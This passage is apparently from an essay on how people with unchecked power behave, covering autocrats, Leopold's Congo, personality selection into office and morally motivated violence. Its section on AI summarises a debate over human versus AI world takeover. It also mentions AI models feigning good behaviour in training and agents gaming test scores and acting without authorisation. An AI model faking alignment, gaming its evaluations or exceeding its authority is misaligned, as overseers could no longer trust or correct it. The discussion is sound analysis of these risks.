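The second part of the theory is about loyalty. A supporter who helps a rival take over may be discarded afterward. If the rival picked his coalition at random from a selectorate of size *S*, the supporter would have a *W*/*S* chance of being included. With 1,000 places and 5 million candidates, that is one in 5,000. He would be risking a fortune, so the ruler can keep him loyal for much less than $100,000 and keep the rest. In a democracy, the coalition might be half of the selectorate, and everyone drinks the clean water whoever is in office. Supporters lose little by deserting, so the ruler must spend nearly everything on keeping them happy.

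This would explain why dictators can survive failures that would force an elected leader out of office. But autocrats are more likely than democratic leaders to lose power in their first couple of years, and less likely afterwards. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this gives new autocrats a reason to imitate democratic leaders until they are secure, which makes a ruler's early record a poor guide to his later conduct.

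In this theory, a ruler's character still matters, because he can spend the money he doesn't need for his supporters as he likes. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as autocrats who seem to have had the public good in mind. He thinks such people are rare and that most of them have bad ideas. In his view, Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro wanted to help the poor but inflicted great hardship on them.

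### Racism and distance

Leopold's conduct in the Congo fits the theory well, since he relied there on a few armed men and paid them by results. His conduct in Belgium is harder to explain. Early in his reign only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, and child labourers and strikers were not among them. Bueno de Mesquita notes that Belgium was still more democratic than most of Europe. But according to the theory, rulers always prefer a smaller coalition, so Leopold must have had some other motive for campaigning to enlarge the electorate. He may have feared unrest or cared about Belgian workers. He may also be getting credit for laws that parliament would have passed anyway.

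If Leopold did care about Belgian workers, parochialism could explain much of the contrast. Bueno de Mesquita quotes a biographer who was generally hostile to the king but credited him with lifelong "benevolent paternalism" on social questions. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the murderous Leopold was the real one, because only in the Congo was he free to rule as he wished. But both could have been real. A man can sincerely want to relieve the misery of his own people and feel nothing for foreigners he has never seen, especially if his society considers them inferior.

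Leopold's two countries therefore differed both in how much others could check him and in whether he was ruling outsiders. To separate the two explanations, Bueno de Mesquita also looks at Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the independent Congo in 1965, renamed it Zaire and ruled it for 32 years. The comparison also includes the Belgian state, which took over the colony from Leopold in 1908.

| | Others could check the ruler | Almost nobody could check the ruler |
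|---|---|---|
| Ruling his own people | Leopold in Belgium: economic growth and social reform | Mobutu in Zaire: looting, torture and hundreds of thousands of killings |
| Ruling outsiders | Belgian state in the Congo: bad, but much better than Leopold | Leopold in the Congo: forced labour, mutilation and millions of killings |

The descriptions and death tolls are Bueno de Mesquita's. Mobutu's record shows that a ruler can plunder and terrorise a country without racism. But by these figures Leopold was responsible for perhaps ten times as many deaths, so racism may well have made things worse. The two men also made their money differently. Mobutu could live off copper and foreign aid, whereas Leopold's income depended on forcing villagers into the forest.

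The Belgian takeover is hard to explain with selectorate theory. The Congolese had no vote in Belgium, so Belgian politicians had no electoral reason to treat them better than Leopold had. Publicity seems to have helped. Edmund Morel, who worked for a British shipping company, noticed that riches were arriving from the Congo while little except weapons was going back, and concluded that the workers were slaves. The campaign that followed drew on the compassion of people in Europe and America who had nothing to gain. It forced Leopold out, but only after he had ruled the Congo for 23 years.

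The role of distance is harder to judge. Leopold never had to look at what he had ordered, and he might have stopped it if he had seen it. But the men who did the cutting saw it every day, so distance can't explain their conduct.

### Fifty-seven deaths in office

One king's reign cannot show how much a country's fate usually depends on who rules it. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied this question using economic growth. They took 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, and compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after it. They chose these deaths because they are as likely in a boom as in a slump, whereas other changes of leader often happen because the economy is already in trouble.

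Growth fluctuates anyway, so the question was whether it changed more around these deaths than at other times. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of yearly growth, *T* the number of years in each average, and *θ* the extra growth from a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. Let *ρ* be the correlation in quality between a leader and his successor. If leaders make no difference, the variance of the change in growth should be 2*σ*²/*T*. If they do, it should be larger by 2*θ*²(1 − *ρ*). The ratio of the larger variance to the smaller one is

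*J* = 1 + *Tθ*²(1 − *ρ*) / *σ*²

Jones and Olken compared economic growth before and after leaders died in office. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, assuming successive leaders are no more alike than chance would make them. Among autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, enough to make a country about 50 percent richer after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. The effect was strongest under autocrats who faced no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken could detect no effect on growth when democratic leaders died.

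The average change in growth after a ruler's death was almost exactly zero. China's growth rose from 1.7 percent a year under Mao to 5.9 percent afterwards, but elsewhere growth fell. The study therefore shows that unchecked rulers differ greatly and that their subjects benefit or suffer as a result, but not that such rulers are bad for growth on average.

Jones and Olken also tested a version of Acton's claim. If power steadily corrupted rulers, economic growth should have improved most after the deaths of those who had ruled longest, but a ruler's time in office did not predict how growth changed. This is only weak evidence against Acton, because he was thinking of murder rather than economic mismanagement, and a ruler can become more brutal every year while the economy does well.

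Even a good economic record is hard to credit to a particular leader. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant. A country that wanted a benevolent autocrat could easily mistake luck for good leadership.

### Rulers by birth

Most modern autocrats worked hard to gain power, so they may have been unusual people to begin with, whereas hereditary monarchs were born into it. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied 339 monarchs from 13 European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. They took intelligence ratings for each monarch from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who in the early twentieth century had graded royalty using historians' accounts.

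Historians may call a king clever because his country prospered, so a simple correlation between rulers' rated ability and their countries' success would prove little. Ottinger and Voigtländer used differences in inbreeding to address this problem. Royal families had intermarried for centuries without knowing the dangers, and the more inbred heirs tended to be less able. Carlos II of Spain was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. He could not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under his rule. Spain flourished under a later and much less inbred king, Carlos III, who inherited the throne in 1759. Woods called him "enlightened, efficient, just, and sincere".

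Using only the differences in ability that inbreeding predicted, they estimated that a monarch one standard deviation more able than another would add 16 percent to the state's territory and 14 percent to its urban population. Ability made almost no difference where a parliament or other body substantially limited the monarch. In England, the link between the monarch's ability and the country's fortunes disappeared after 1600, as Parliament grew stronger.

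These monarchs are probably the nearest historical equivalent to giving great power to people whom nobody chose for it. But the study provides little evidence about their morals, because Woods deliberately left moral traits out of his ratings, and conquest counts as a success however the conquered people fared. More capable monarchs fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles. The results show that restraints protected countries from incompetent rulers. Neither this study nor Jones and Olken's can show whether heirs were kinder than men who seized the throne.

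### Counting the dead

In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He attributed 138 million of these deaths to totalitarian governments, 29 million to other authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies. Adapting Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt, he concluded that power kills and that governments with absolute power kill the most.

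Rummel collected high and low estimates from published sources and chose a figure between them. This method tends to inflate the total, because estimates can't go below zero but can be exaggerated without limit. In 2004 the historian Tomislav Dulić checked the figures for Yugoslavia and argued that Rummel had relied on poor sources and greatly overestimated the killing. Rummel's figure of 62 million for the Soviet Union is also far higher than most historians have accepted since the Soviet archives opened.

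The totals also depend on what counts as murder. Rummel later raised his figure for the whole century to 262 million, and a third of that came from two decisions. He counted the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward as deliberate killing, which added 38 million deaths, and he added about 50 million for colonial rule after reading about Leopold's Congo.

Still, the difference between dictatorships and democracies is too large for these errors to explain. If Rummel had overstated the Soviet and Chinese Communist killings fivefold, dictatorships would still have killed more than forty times as many people as democracies. But the Soviet Union, Communist China, Nazi Germany and Nationalist China account for about three-quarters of his original total, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical dictator does. And nearly all the victims he attributed to democracies were foreigners, many of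 them civilians killed by wartime bombing. Voters who can restrain a government from killing them may not restrain it from killing foreigners.

### Repression in ordinary years

Davenport's *The Promise of Democratic Pacification* covers less extreme repression in 137 countries from 1976 to 1996. For each country and year, it combines a rating of restrictions on civil liberties with a rating of violence (political imprisonment, torture and killing). The table shows how many country-years fell into each category.

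| Restrictions on liberties | Low violence | Medium violence | High violence | Share with high violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 659 | 19 | 45 | 6% |
| Medium | 599 | 395 | 234 | 19% |
| High | 300 | 269 | 295 | 34% |

Governments that restricted people most were also the most violent overall. Yet low violence was about as common among them as high violence, and Qatar in the mid-1990s is one of the milder examples. Some of the milder governments may have had humane rulers, while others may have had subjects too frightened to resist or too comfortable to want to.

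Davenport then tested whether governments were less repressive when other institutions could constrain the head of government. With such constraints, most combinations of restriction and violence became less common, but the combination of few restrictions and high violence became more common. War and domestic unrest often mattered more than constraints did. In *Peace by Piece*, Armstrong and Davenport compared features of democracy. They found that no single institution reduced repression much by itself, but that open political competition reduced it more than formal limits on the executive did.

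*When do democracies repress less* (2021) describes a consensus that full democracies are less repressive than other governments, despite mixed results in individual studies. The reason is less clear. Political Violence at Glance's *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* (2015) reports that democracies used lethal force against dissidents about 24 percent less often in the raw data. The difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the dissidents' tactics and demands and for other features of the government. Perhaps democracies kill fewer dissidents mainly because fewer of their opponents turn to violence. It may also be easier to establish democracy in a country that is already peaceful.

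### Rulers who gave up power

Some rulers have given up power they could probably have kept. George Washington resigned his command after winning the American War of Independence and later left the presidency after two terms. Joaquim Chissano, who became president of Mozambique in 1986, made peace with its rebels and introduced multi-party elections. He could have run again but stepped down in 2005. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan inherited nearly absolute power as a teenager, prepared his country for elections that many of his subjects did not want, and abdicated in 2006.

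Constraint explains part of this. According to selectorate theory, rulers share power when they lack the means to fight their opponents or buy them off. Chissano inherited a civil war and an economy that, by Jones and Olken's figures, had been shrinking by 7.7 percent a year. Washington would have had to impose his rule on thirteen states that had just fought a king. The theory explains Bhutan less well, because no rebellion forced the king to share power, although he may have thought that his dynasty would last longer if it had less power.

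Upbringing may also have mattered. Educated Americans of Washington's time admired Cincinnatus, the Roman who saved his city and went back to his farm, and Washington seems to have wanted the same reputation. But plenty of ambitious men have admired Cincinnatus without following his example. A royal upbringing can't be the explanation either, since Leopold had one too. Character is the remaining explanation, but we usually infer a ruler's character from the decision we want to explain. Nobody could have confidently predicted which of these men would step down.

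A ruler who gives up power may still have used it harshly. The Roman general Sulla made himself dictator, had thousands of his enemies killed, and then retired to the country. Washington held more than a hundred people in slavery, the most complete power he ever had, and freed them only in his will. The king of Bhutan who later gave his subjects the vote had presided over a government that stripped many Nepali speakers of their citizenship around 1990. About 100,000 people left the country, many of them under duress.

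The autocrats whom Bueno de Mesquita praises have mixed records too. Lee Kuan Yew's government held some opponents for years without trial. People benefited from Deng's economic reforms, but he was also China's most powerful leader in 1989, when soldiers killed protesters in Beijing. Davenport cites China in that year as an example of the highest levels of both restriction and violence.

### What every ruler has lacked

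Rulers are not a random sample of humanity, so we cannot estimate from these histories what share of ordinary people would rule like Leopold. The histories do show that someone who behaves decently under constraint may not do so once it is gone, and that a ruler may treat one population well while he destroys another. Some people have held enormous power without committing atrocities, but their subjects depended on the ruler's character because no one could force him or her to behave well.

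No ruler has ever been completely unchecked, because all of them have needed other people and all have been mortal. Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold and Mobutu both lost power once people knew they were terminally ill, because a dying man can't promise to keep paying his supporters. Mao's hold on China's economy ended with his death. A ruler with godlike capability might need no supporters and might not die.

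A ruler whom nobody could threaten would not necessarily be worse. Rulers often kill because they fear rivals, and Davenport's results suggest that conflict is among the strongest causes of repression. He would lose that motive, and he might lose the motive of greed as well. Leopold's men cut off hands because he wanted rubber and needed the Congolese to collect it. If he could have made all the rubber he wanted without them, he would have had no reason to enslave them, but he would also have had no further use for the people living on land he owned.

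## Would those who gain supreme power be ordinary people?

Leopold inherited the Belgian throne, but he got the Congo only after years of scheming. Most men with his wealth and position would not have made the effort. Few people try to rule anyone, and those who try and beat their rivals may be unusual in ways that matter to their subjects. If so, many of the people who gain supreme power could be ruthless even though hardly anyone else is.

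### A lottery with unequal tickets

Suppose that 1 percent of people are ruthless, meaning they would ruin or kill others to get what they want, and that each of them is 20 times as likely as anyone else to gain supreme power. This is like a lottery among 10,000 people in which the 9,900 who are not ruthless get one ticket each and the 100 who are ruthless get 20 each. The ruthless would hold 2,000 of the 11,900 tickets, so a ruthless person would win about 17 percent of the time.

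More generally, if a share *p* of the population is ruthless and each ruthless person is *k* times as likely as anyone else to gain power, the share of ruthless people among those who gain it is

*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

The table shows how the result changes with each number.

| Ruthless share of the population | 5 times as likely | 20 times as likely | 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
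| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |

When ruthless people hold few of the tickets, doubling either number nearly doubles the result. Once they hold most of them, further increases change the result less, because the ruthless are mainly competing with one another.

Nobody has measured either number for supreme power. A multiplier of 20 can build up from smaller advantages. If ruthless people are three times as likely as others to win each of three successive offices, they are 27 times as likely to reach the top. The advantage could also shrink on the way up if colleagues learn to distrust them.

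Even with a multiplier of 20, five out of six people who gain supreme power are not ruthless, so selection doesn't make ordinary ethics irrelevant. But if a ruthless ruler does ten times as much harm as any other, the 17 percent who are ruthless would do about two-thirds of the harm. And a country that has ten rulers in a row, each with the same 17 percent chance of being ruthless, has an 84 percent chance of getting at least one.

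### Malevolent traits

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that certain traits make people both want power more and do more harm once they have it. They focus on four traits. *Machiavellianism* is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with little interest in morality and a strong interest in power or wealth. *Narcissism* is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration. *Psychopathy* combines boldness, callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt. *Sadism* is taking pleasure in other people's pain. Psychologists call these four traits the Dark Tetrad, and the first three the Dark Triad.

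People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. The traits also come in degrees. Plenty of people flatter their bosses or enjoy a political opponent's embarrassment, but Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" only if they have at least some of the traits to an extreme degree. The "1 percent" in the lottery therefore depends on where one sets the cutoff.

Machiavellian and narcissistic people often crave power or fame, so they are likely to try harder to get it. Where politics is violent, they also have an advantage over rivals who are reluctant to betray or murder anyone. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent rulers to take more risks, make more threats and be more drawn to extremist ideologies than other rulers. A sadist might also cause suffering that serves no other purpose. Executing the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 may have protected Hitler,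 but he had them hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed, and according to his minister Albert Speer he watched the film again and again.

The examples of a few notorious dictators cannot establish how much personality matters. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in rulers who did great harm, and that political instability can both cause atrocities and help malevolent people rise. As evidence that personality matters, they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. However, Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, whereas nobody managed to remove Stalin, so constraints on their power may explain part of the difference. Althaus and Baumann describe the evidence that malevolent leaders make wars, extremism and tyranny more likely as "fairly weak". They also think extremist ideologies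 have probably done more damage in history than the personalities of individual leaders.

### Who becomes a leader?

Psychologists have tested the link between psychopathy and leadership mostly in business. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined results from 92 samples. People with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, but the correlation was weak and appeared almost only among men. Such leaders were slightly less effective than others and much less inspiring. Landay and colleagues concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders in organisations "may be overblown".

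How much a weak correlation matters depends on what it implies about extreme cases. Suppose leaders score a fifth of a standard deviation higher than other people on average, which psychologists would usually call a small difference, and that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. Then about 1.7 percent of leaders would score as high as the top 1 percent of everyone else. For that figure to reach 17 percent, leaders would have to average about 1.4 standard deviations above other people, and nothing in the business research suggests a gap that large.

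Business research could still underestimate the danger. Althaus and Baumann note that most measures of psychopathy include impulsiveness, which probably holds a career back. They worry most about callous people who are self-controlled and know how to hide their callousness. Companies can also dismiss managers who go too far, and managers seldom need to order killings to get promoted. Writing for SPSP, an association of American psychologists, Landay and Harms interpreted their own results less reassuringly. They thought the average chief executive was unlikely to be a psychopath, but that organisations were failing to screen out dangerous men at all.

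Politics can select for good qualities too. Sweden used to give nearly all its young men an intelligence test for military service. A psychologist then interviewed those who did well enough and rated their capacity for leadership, including qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of candidates for local councils and parliament. Mayors scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the average man on both intelligence and leadership. Elected politicians also outscored their own brothers, so a privileged upbringing doesn't explain the result. Those in higher offices tended to be more intelligent.

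Those findings contradict the idea that politics attracts people who can't succeed at anything else. They are much weaker evidence about whether politicians are decent, because the study did not measure honesty or cruelty, and intelligence and steady nerves are also useful to a tyrant. Dal Bó and colleagues also warn against generalising from Sweden, which has been a stable democracy for a century.

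In *Too honest and humble to run for office?*, Van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland about their personalities and political ambitions. One trait they measured, *honesty-humility*, is close to decency. It combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed, and people who score low on it tend to score high on the Dark Triad. The table shows their statistical model's predictions for people at the two ends of the honesty-humility scale.

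| | Lowest honesty-humility | Highest honesty-humility |
|---|---|---|
| Has thought about running for office | 38% | 13% |
| Feels at least somewhat qualified | 65% | 29% |
| Someone has asked them to run | 14% | 6% |
| Has run | 21% | 2% |

The tenfold difference in who runs is less alarming than it looks, because few people are at either extreme. Between 7 and 9 percent of respondents said they had run, depending on how missing answers are treated, so those at the bottom of the scale were only two or three times as likely to have run as the average respondent. At three times the average rate, a group that makes up 1 percent of the population would supply about 3 percent of candidates. But running is only one early step toward supreme power, and a similar advantage at each later step would soon compound.

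One flaw in the survey is that dishonest people may be more willing to say they ran for office when they didn't. Politicians' descriptions of themselves are no easier to trust. Schumacher and Zettler (2019), in *House of Cards or West Wing?*, found that 239 candidates for the Danish parliament rated themselves much *higher* on honesty-humility than ordinary citizens did. Danish parties may weed out dishonest people before an election, or candidates may have learned to describe themselves as voters would like them to be. Politics may also attract people for opposite reasons. Van de Wardt and colleagues cite research in which Americans with more empathy were more likely to run for office, as were those with more narcissism.

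### The route to power

The right multiplier varies between societies because it depends heavily on how people gain power. Althaus and Baumann point out that a lottery among citizens would produce malevolent rulers at the same rate as malevolent people occur in the population, so the multiplier would be 1. They say the same of hereditary monarchy. That may be slightly too low, since many dynasties descend from someone who fought for a throne, and Althaus and Baumann think that malevolent traits are partly genetic. Careful selection could bring the multiplier below 1. A revolution or civil war probably pushes it well above 1, because scruples are a bigger handicap in those conflicts than in a council election.

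Careful selection requires people to recognise malevolence, and they often fail. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but added, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin". A candidate can also lie on a personality questionnaire, and a charming one may have fooled his friends.

Anyone who seized supreme power over the whole world would have to be willing to override everybody else, which most people are not. But they wouldn't have to be cruel. An idealist who was sure that only he could prevent a catastrophe might also try it, so people selected for their willingness to break rules would include some with good intentions.

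### Would an AI be worse?

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes it over for itself. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, called this a rough note and was unsure of its conclusions, but leaned towards thinking the AI would be less bad.

Davidson first compared the average person with the average AI. He argued that evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and that everyday life often still does. Developers, by contrast, reward AI models for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than any society can monitor its members. Davidson thought the models of the time already lived up to human moral standards better than humans do.

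However, the average matters less than it seems, because an average person or AI might never seize power. Davidson was much less certain about the values of future AI systems than about those of people, and greater uncertainty makes very bad values more likely. So even if AI systems have better values on average, those that seize power could have worse values than the humans who do. As an invented example, suppose humans average 0 on a scale of how good their values are, with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those below −2 seize power, the humans who do so will average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

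Davidson then argued that this picture was not quite right, because most people refrain from seizing power more out of respect for law, property and other people's freedom than because their ultimate goals are good. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values, since a system might try to impose good values by force.

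A human takeover also looks worse when we consider who would be likely to carry it out. People vary widely in how moral they are, and Davidson expected that anyone who took over the world would probably be self-obsessed and high in Dark Triad traits. Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with goals that make no sense to us might destroy people in its way but would have no obvious reason to torture them.

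His main counterpoint was that a ruler who controlled the whole world and had technology to supply anything he wanted would have little left to gain by mistreating people, so he might behave better once he felt secure. This offers little reassurance if the ruler is a sadist or wants revenge, because he would want people to suffer even if he gained nothing else from it.

Davidson also doubted his own optimism about AI. He expected developers to train future systems increasingly on automated tasks such as programming, where they are rewarded for getting things done rather than being kind. If such a system took over, it might fill the future with efficient activity of no value to anyone.

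Readers debated the note on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of AI, under the title *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Several objected that AI models only *act* nice. They argued that a system clever enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals, because that would earn the reward, so its good behaviour would be no evidence of good goals. Others asked what it means to say that a model is only playing a kind character if it never stops. That is a fair question about situations people can test, but nobody can test how a model behaves when it really controls the world. For the same reason, it is hard to tell a just man from one who has not yet found Gyges' ring.

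Davidson's belief that AI models are nicer than people is based on the systems of early 2025. Since then, AI agents have gamed the scoring of their tests, and in 2026 developers reported cases of agents acting without authorisation. These actions are evidence that AI agents can ignore the limits of their authority, not that they are malicious. Davidson thought an AI takeover would involve this kind of failure.

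Other commenters on LessWrong thought an AI takeover much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction, because hardly anyone wants humanity to die out and even a tyrant usually wants people around to love, obey or fear him. One participant replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a Hitler who needed nobody might kill almost everyone and keep AI companions instead. A critic of this reply argued that extinction would still be far worse, because survivors might one day build a better world.

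That hope depends on the tyranny ending. A human ruler's tyranny seems easier to recover from than an AI's because he can die or change his mind, though he would presumably ask his AI systems how to stay in power, and they might find a way to keep him alive. One commenter thought that a dictator would care little about distant galaxies, so people there might live well. Another answered that many people have ugly opinions about how everyone should live, and that a selfish ruler would want the galaxies' resources for himself.

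Much of this disagreement is about which outcome is worst. Someone who thinks nothing could be worse than extinction has reason to fear the AI more, while someone who thinks endless torture would be worse has reason to fear the human more, even if most human rulers would be tolerable.

The two kinds of takeover may also overlap. As one commenter observed, any person who took over the world would rely on AI to watch, decide and act for him. His own character would matter more than any previous tyrant's if his AI systems carried out any order. If they refused the worst orders, he would depend on them somewhat as earlier tyrants depended on their soldiers.

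## How can sincere morality lead to oppression and war?

Tyrants have depended on soldiers and policemen, many of whom had never sought power over anyone. Some obeyed out of fear or for the pay, but others thought they were doing the right thing. If people can commit atrocities because of their ethics, keeping ruthless people out of office is not enough, because a decent ruler with decent helpers could also be dangerous.

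### Violence that feels right

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated. They mean that people who hurt or kill usually feel, as they do it, that the victim ought to suffer, not that the violence is justified. On this theory, people use violence to make their relationships what they think they should be. A father beats a disobedient son to uphold his authority, a man kills his brother's murderer to get even, or a gang attacks a member who has betrayed it, and any of them might be ashamed to do nothing.

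Their evidence is a survey of violent practices in many cultures, from initiation rites to torture. In the closing chapter, *The dénouement*, Fiske and Rai concede that nobody can say what proportion of violence is morally motivated, so their "most" is an impression from wide reading, not a count. They say their thesis would be false if psychopaths, who largely lack moral emotions, committed most violence.

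Chris Knight (2015), in a review also titled *Virtuous Violence*, objected that they stretch the idea to cover almost everything people do. In their account, even a bank robber who shoots someone is probably trying to raise his standing among his peers or get even with rivals. If wanting to impress people counts as a moral motive, hardly any violence could count against the thesis. *Honor in the Wild* describes a case that is hard to classify. Among the Sarakatsan shepherds of Greece, a man who retaliates violently gains honour, and his reputation deters others from touching his family or property. He may sincerely believe he has to kill, but he also benefits from it.

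Experiments support a narrower claim. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) argued that failing to see victims as human makes people more willing to harm them as a means to something else, but not for moral reasons. Many psychologists have thought that it explains violence more generally. In one experiment, 363 people imagined breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man, while others learned his name, age, appearance and something of his character. Those details made people less willing to hurt him for money but made no difference to those punishing him. The difference between these two results narrowly missed statistical significance.

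The same researchers found a similar pattern in attitudes to drone strikes. People who credited Iraqi civilians with less capacity for thought and feeling were more willing to support strikes that killed civilians, but there was no such link for strikes on terrorists. FORRT's *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* lists one replication of this research, from 2024, and classifies it as successful.

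Rai and his colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a punisher wants his victim to feel the punishment and understand the reason for it, which only a human being can do. If they are right, showing a persecutor that heretics think and suffer as he does might not stop him, because he already believes they do.

In *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (2025), Landry, Ghezae and colleagues disagree with Rai and his colleagues about how much dehumanisation matters. Across earlier studies totalling 128,022 participants, they found that people who denied a group's humanity were more likely to support violence against it, even after allowing for how much they disliked the group. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Landry and colleagues studied people who openly rate a group as less than human, for instance on the ape-to-man drawing. Rai and his colleagues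 asked whether victims could plan, feel pain or love, and defended this narrower measure in *Reply to Fincher et al* (2018). Landry and colleagues also think dehumanisation and moral motives can work together, since someone who believes a group is depraved beyond hope may see killing its members as a duty.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a unit of about 500 German policemen, mostly from Hamburg, who committed mass murder. Many were middle-aged working men, too old for the army, who had grown up before the Nazis came to power. Browning relied mainly on what the men told prosecutors in the 1960s.

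On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, assembled them outside the Polish village of Józefów. With tears in his eyes, he told them they had to round up the village's Jews, send away the men who were fit for work and shoot everyone else. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The rest killed around 1,500 people that day, though some found ways to avoid shooting or stopped partway through. Over the next sixteen months, by Browning's count, the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced another 45,000 onto trains to the Treblinka death camp.

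Browning attributed much of this to conformity. Someone had to do the shooting, so a man who stepped out was leaving a horrible job to his comrades, and he might also seem to be reproaching them. Most of those who refused said they were too weak, which let the others go on thinking of themselves as strong. Fear of punishment can't explain what the men did, because Trapp had offered them a way out, and Browning noted that no defendant in the postwar trials had ever documented a case in which a German was severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

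Loyalty to comrades is a moral motive, and helping your group is one of the seven kinds of behaviour that people seem to approve of everywhere. But fear of looking like a coward is closer to vanity, and Browning also mentioned obedience, ambition, propaganda and the numbing effect of repeated killing. Some of the men gave reasons that sound like conscience. Trapp reminded them that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. One policeman said he had shot only children, after the man next to him had shot their mothers, because a child could not live without its mother. He said he told himself he was releasing them. He told investigators this two decades later, and may have invented the reason after the killings.

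Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist, used many of the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and accused Browning of believing too many excuses. He argued that the men killed because they thought it was right, having learned from German culture that Jews were a deadly evil. He cited as evidence cruelty that nobody had ordered and photographs that the killers took as souvenirs. Browning replied that anyone who throws out all testimony of reluctance will be left with evidence of enthusiasm. He also pointed to a small group of Luxembourgers in the battalion, who had not grown up in Germany but seem to have behaved much like the others.

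Most historians have thought Goldhagen's explanation too simple, but both his account and Browning's give reason to distrust ordinary ethics. If Goldhagen was right, the men followed a monstrous belief about who deserved to die. If Browning was right, many of them had no such belief and killed partly because they felt they owed it to one another. All the men had the same general morality to draw on. One lieutenant, Heinz Buchmann, did say outright that he would not shoot defenceless women and children, and Trapp gave him other duties.

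### Oppression with a clear conscience

The policemen at Józefów killed strangers in a foreign country, but governments more often use moral reasons to control people at home. The psychologist Linda Skitka studies *moral convictions*, attitudes that people hold as a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or custom. Two people may oppose a nuclear power station equally strongly, one because it is expensive and the other because she thinks it is wrong. In 2005 Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis reported that people with stronger moral convictions were less willing to have someone who disagreed as a friend or neighbour, and sat farther away from a person they expected to disagree with. Groups that discussed a morally divisive subject showed less goodwill and found it harder to agree even on a procedure for settling it.

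These results held after the researchers controlled for how extreme and important the attitudes were. But moving a chair is a very mild kind of intolerance. Researchers also can't assign moral convictions at random, so less tolerant people may be quicker to see issues as moral.

Such intolerance can turn into oppression through **punishment**. In a 2001 experiment, Skitka and David Houston had people read about a murder suspect who was either executed after a full trial or killed by a vigilante. When the suspect was clearly guilty, people thought the two deaths were about equally fair. Someone who is certain of guilt may therefore see a fair trial as a formality, and certainty is common among persecutors. A ruler also has less reason to fear revenge than someone who punishes an equal, so he can go on punishing until his own sense of justice is satisfied.

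Rules about purity are especially intrusive, because a person who thinks an act defiles the community has a reason to stop it even when it is private and hurts nobody. In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing for a sexual relationship with another man, and he accepted hormone injections as an alternative to prison. Enforcing such rules fully would require watching everyone all the time. The British government could not do that in 1952, so many men escaped prosecution.

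In **paternalism**, the oppressor means to benefit the victim. From the nineteenth century until the 1990s, Canada sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools, mostly run by churches. The schools forbade many of them to speak their own languages, and thousands died. Officials also wanted land and a cheap way to end treaty obligations, but many teachers and missionaries believed they were saving the children from poverty and damnation. The writer C. S. Lewis thought this the most oppressive kind of tyranny, because a robber's greed may eventually be satisfied, whereas people who torment victims for the victims' own good do so with the approval of their consciences.

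### How self-sacrifice could have evolved with war

A missionary who suffers for his cause and a soldier who dies for his country are both acting unselfishly. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) suggest how willingness to die for one's group could have evolved together with hostility to outsiders, a combination they call *parochial altruism*. In their model, parochialism always includes hostility.

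In the model, an altruist gives up an amount *c* to produce a benefit *b*, which all *n* members of his group share equally. The group gains because *b* is larger than *c*, but his own share is only *b*/*n*, so he ends up worse off by *c* − *b*/*n* than if he had done nothing. A parochial person also loses, because he gets none of the benefits of trading and sharing risks with other groups. Natural selection within a group should therefore eliminate both altruism and parochialism.

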